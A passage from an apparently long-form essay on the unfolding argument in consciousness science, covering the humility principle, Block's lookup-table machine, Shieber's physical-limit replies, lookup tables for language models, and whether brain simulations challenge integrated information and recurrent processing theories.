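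One option they offer is a "humility principle", under which consciousness researchers should for now make no claims about systems that differ substantially from humans. A theory that follows this principle avoids both horns of the dilemma, because it makes no claim about robots that a feedforward robot could refute, and experimenters can still test it on people. Usher and colleagues suggest using magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt recurrent processing in one brain area, to find out whether this changes the experience of the subjects, who would include the experimenters themselves.

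Usher and colleagues anticipate the objection that an experimenter should replace the recurrent circuit with a feedforward equivalent, not just disrupt it. They reply that the result would still be valid for humans, even if it left the robot's case open. This concedes too little, because a pulse that disrupts the loops also disrupts whatever the loops were doing, and they expect the pulse to have functional effects. If the subject stops seeing a picture, the cause could be the missing loops or the missing function. Only an operation that removed the loops and preserved the function could distinguish these causes.

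The patient with the auditory implant is also a difficult case for the humility principle, because the patient is human and differs from the experimenter in only one part of the brain. The implant sends the rest of the brain the same impulses as before. A defender of the principle could say that the implant still breaks the link between experience and report, but only the theory supports that claim.

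In their 2020 paper, Doerig and colleagues ask that a theory centred on the ordinary human brain either extend to other systems or come with a strong argument that only humans can be conscious. They want proponents of theories that fail this criterion to respond to it, but they do not propose discarding those theories. Their analogy is Microsoft Word, which runs on several operating systems, so examining the Windows version alone would not show which features every version must have. They also print a brain scan of a patient with greatly reduced brain volume who, they write, lives a normal life. A theory that ties consciousness to standard anatomy is hard to apply to this person.

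Their demand is reasonable for a finished theory but premature for an early one. Physiologists could study the human heart before deciding what an octopus's hearts had in common with it. But proponents of integrated information theory already apply it far beyond humans. Albantakis and colleagues write that digital computers might in principle emulate anything conscious humans do without experiencing anything like what we experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* says both that researchers can validate a theory only in healthy adults who can report their experiences and that a comprehensive theory must cover a wide range of physical systems. Someone who draws conclusions about computers from evidence about humans cannot then object that feedforward robots are too unlike us to consider.

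Adam Safron takes a more moderate position in *Integrated world modeling theory expanded*. He accepts that the functions associated with consciousness may not strictly require recurrence, but thinks recurrence may be needed in practice because unfolding would use too many resources. This could explain why every conscious animal has loops, but it would not support the stronger claim that a feedforward system would lack consciousness even if it performed the same functions.

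### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers had a similar dispute over a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. Ned Block described it in 1981 to show that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Programmers list every sensible conversation that fits in a test of fixed length, such as an hour. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. Its answers are as good as those of the people who wrote the list, but Block thought the machine itself was about as intelligent as a toaster.

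The list would be too long to build. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so there are more plausible texts of under fifty words than atoms in the observable universe. Block replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, not practical or even consistent with the laws of nature. He was attacking an analysis of what intelligence is, which a single conceivable exception can refute. He added that if matter were infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, a head-sized volume there might hold the whole list.

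The computer scientist Stuart Shieber answered this in papers from 2007 and 2014. He accepted that a conversation cannot prove intelligence by logic alone, but argued that it can still be good evidence about machines that could exist. If a large enough table is physically impossible, a machine that passes the test must be doing something else. His 2014 paper also considers signal travel time within the machine. For example, if each reply must come within ten seconds, every entry has to lie within 1.5 million kilometres for a signal to get there and back. A solid ball of that radius with one entry per atom would hold about 10⁵⁷ entries, enough for conversations of only about 190 characters. Shieber concluded that any conversation short enough for such a machine would be too short to count as a Turing test.

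A similar exchange has taken place over Hoel's argument that large language models are not conscious. Hoel compares a model with a lookup table that gives the same outputs. The blogger julianrdcosta calculated in *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* that such a table for Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, would take up 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. The model itself takes up about 40 gigabytes. Because nobody could build the table, julianrdcosta argues, nobody could obtain the observations that Hoel's comparison needs.

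A reply below the post, evidently from Hoel, compares this to dismissing a well-defined machine that would disprove general relativity on the grounds that it was too big to build. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because such a machine would have to do something the theory forbids. Here, both sides agree about what the lookup table would do and disagree about whether its behavior would be evidence of experience.

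Hoel also proposes a substitute that need not be large, the shortest program that computes the same function. By definition, it is no longer than the program it replaces. But no general method can find the shortest program for every function. The program may also contain loops, so it does not help establish that loops are unnecessary.

Physical limits are a much weaker objection to the unfolding argument than to Block's machine. Shieber's reasoning rules out a table covering an hour of conversation, but not a chain of copies of the network, because the chain grows only in proportion to the time it covers. Julianrdcosta concludes that behaviour like a language model's must come from something with a nontrivial internal structure. A chain of copies qualifies, since each copy does the same processing as the original. Pythia-12b also has no loops within a single pass through its layers.

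Block's argument relies on the reader's confidence that a machine which only looks up answers is not intelligent. Doerig and colleagues, by contrast, argue that no experiment could settle whether a chain is conscious, so they do not need anyone to be confident either way. But because their argument is about what experiments could show, they cannot simply borrow Block's reply that logical possibility is enough.

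Usher and colleagues use Block's machine to argue that the unfolding argument proves too much, because systems that behave alike can follow different procedures, and the same reasoning would also make theories about mental procedures untestable. The physical impossibility of the lookup table weakens that example, but they have others. One program may sort a list by dividing it into smaller lists, and another by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items. Both produce the same result and run on an ordinary laptop. An experimenter could often tell them apart by how long they take, as Usher and colleagues partly acknowledge. The unfolding argument's example avoids this problem, because timing does not distinguish a chain of copies from its original within the horizon.

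### Simulating the brain instead

In 2022, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig proposed a version of the argument that doesn't use feedforward networks. A computer simulates a person's brain and controls a robot, which behaves as the person would. If a causal structure theory implies that the person is conscious and the robot is not, its defender faces the original dilemma. Premise 2 now claims that a brain and its simulation behave alike.

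This version avoids the time limit and the growth in size because the computer stores only the brain's current state and overwrites it at each step. Simulating eighty years therefore takes no more memory than simulating one second. The computer can update synapses that change with learning in the same way. Speed is still a problem, but a smaller one. Updating 100 trillion synapses every millisecond, with one operation for each, takes 10¹⁷ operations per second. The fastest supercomputers can perform about ten times as many, although moving data in and out of memory would slow them down. A faithful model would also need more than one operation per synapse, and nobody has measured every connection in a human brain.

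A digital simulation also cannot follow a continuous, chaotic brain exactly. Klatzmann and Doerig compare this to weather modelling. Tiny numerical errors soon make a forecast differ from the actual weather, but a computer can still reproduce how hurricanes form and how large and fast they become. A simulated brain might likewise depart from the original's exact activity while preserving its typical patterns. If the brain is noisy, an experimenter could not fairly demand more. Klatzmann and Doerig leave open whether a simulation might miss something crucial for consciousness, but they ask anyone who thinks so to provide arguments and experiments.

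The new version has these advantages, but it needs a premise about the computer's own consciousness. A feedforward network provably has zero Φ, but no such proof applies to computers, because they contain physical loops. In *Consciousness*, Tononi and Koch write only that they "suspect" a computer would break down into many tiny complexes with little integrated information, because each circuit element is directly connected to few others. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) also calls this likely, whatever software the computer runs. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) says more strongly that the theory denies consciousness even to a flawless brain simulation, but this claim rests on the same expectation.

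This expectation follows from integrated information theory's focus on what a physical system can do to itself. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains that a serial computer that simulates recursion does not thereby have the cause-effect structure of a recurrent system. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* describes a worked example by Findlay and colleagues (2024), in which a toy computer simulated a small integrated system but had a fundamentally different structure. This supports the premise for one simple design. For a full-sized computer, the premise remains an estimate, but the theory's proponents can hardly reject it because they made the estimate themselves.

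The premise also depends on the hardware. *What we are is more than what we do* accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. A robot with such a brain would therefore create no dilemma for the theory, so the critic needs a robot that runs on a conventional computer.

This version of the argument may not work against Lamme's theory. Some researchers interpret recurrent processing as a feature of the algorithm rather than of the physical connections that implement it. A simulated brain follows a recurrent algorithm, so on this interpretation the theory can count both the person and the robot as conscious, and their identical behaviour is not a problem. To challenge the theory on this interpretation, a critic would still need a system whose algorithm has no recurrence, and so would have to return to the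 unfolded network and its limited horizon.
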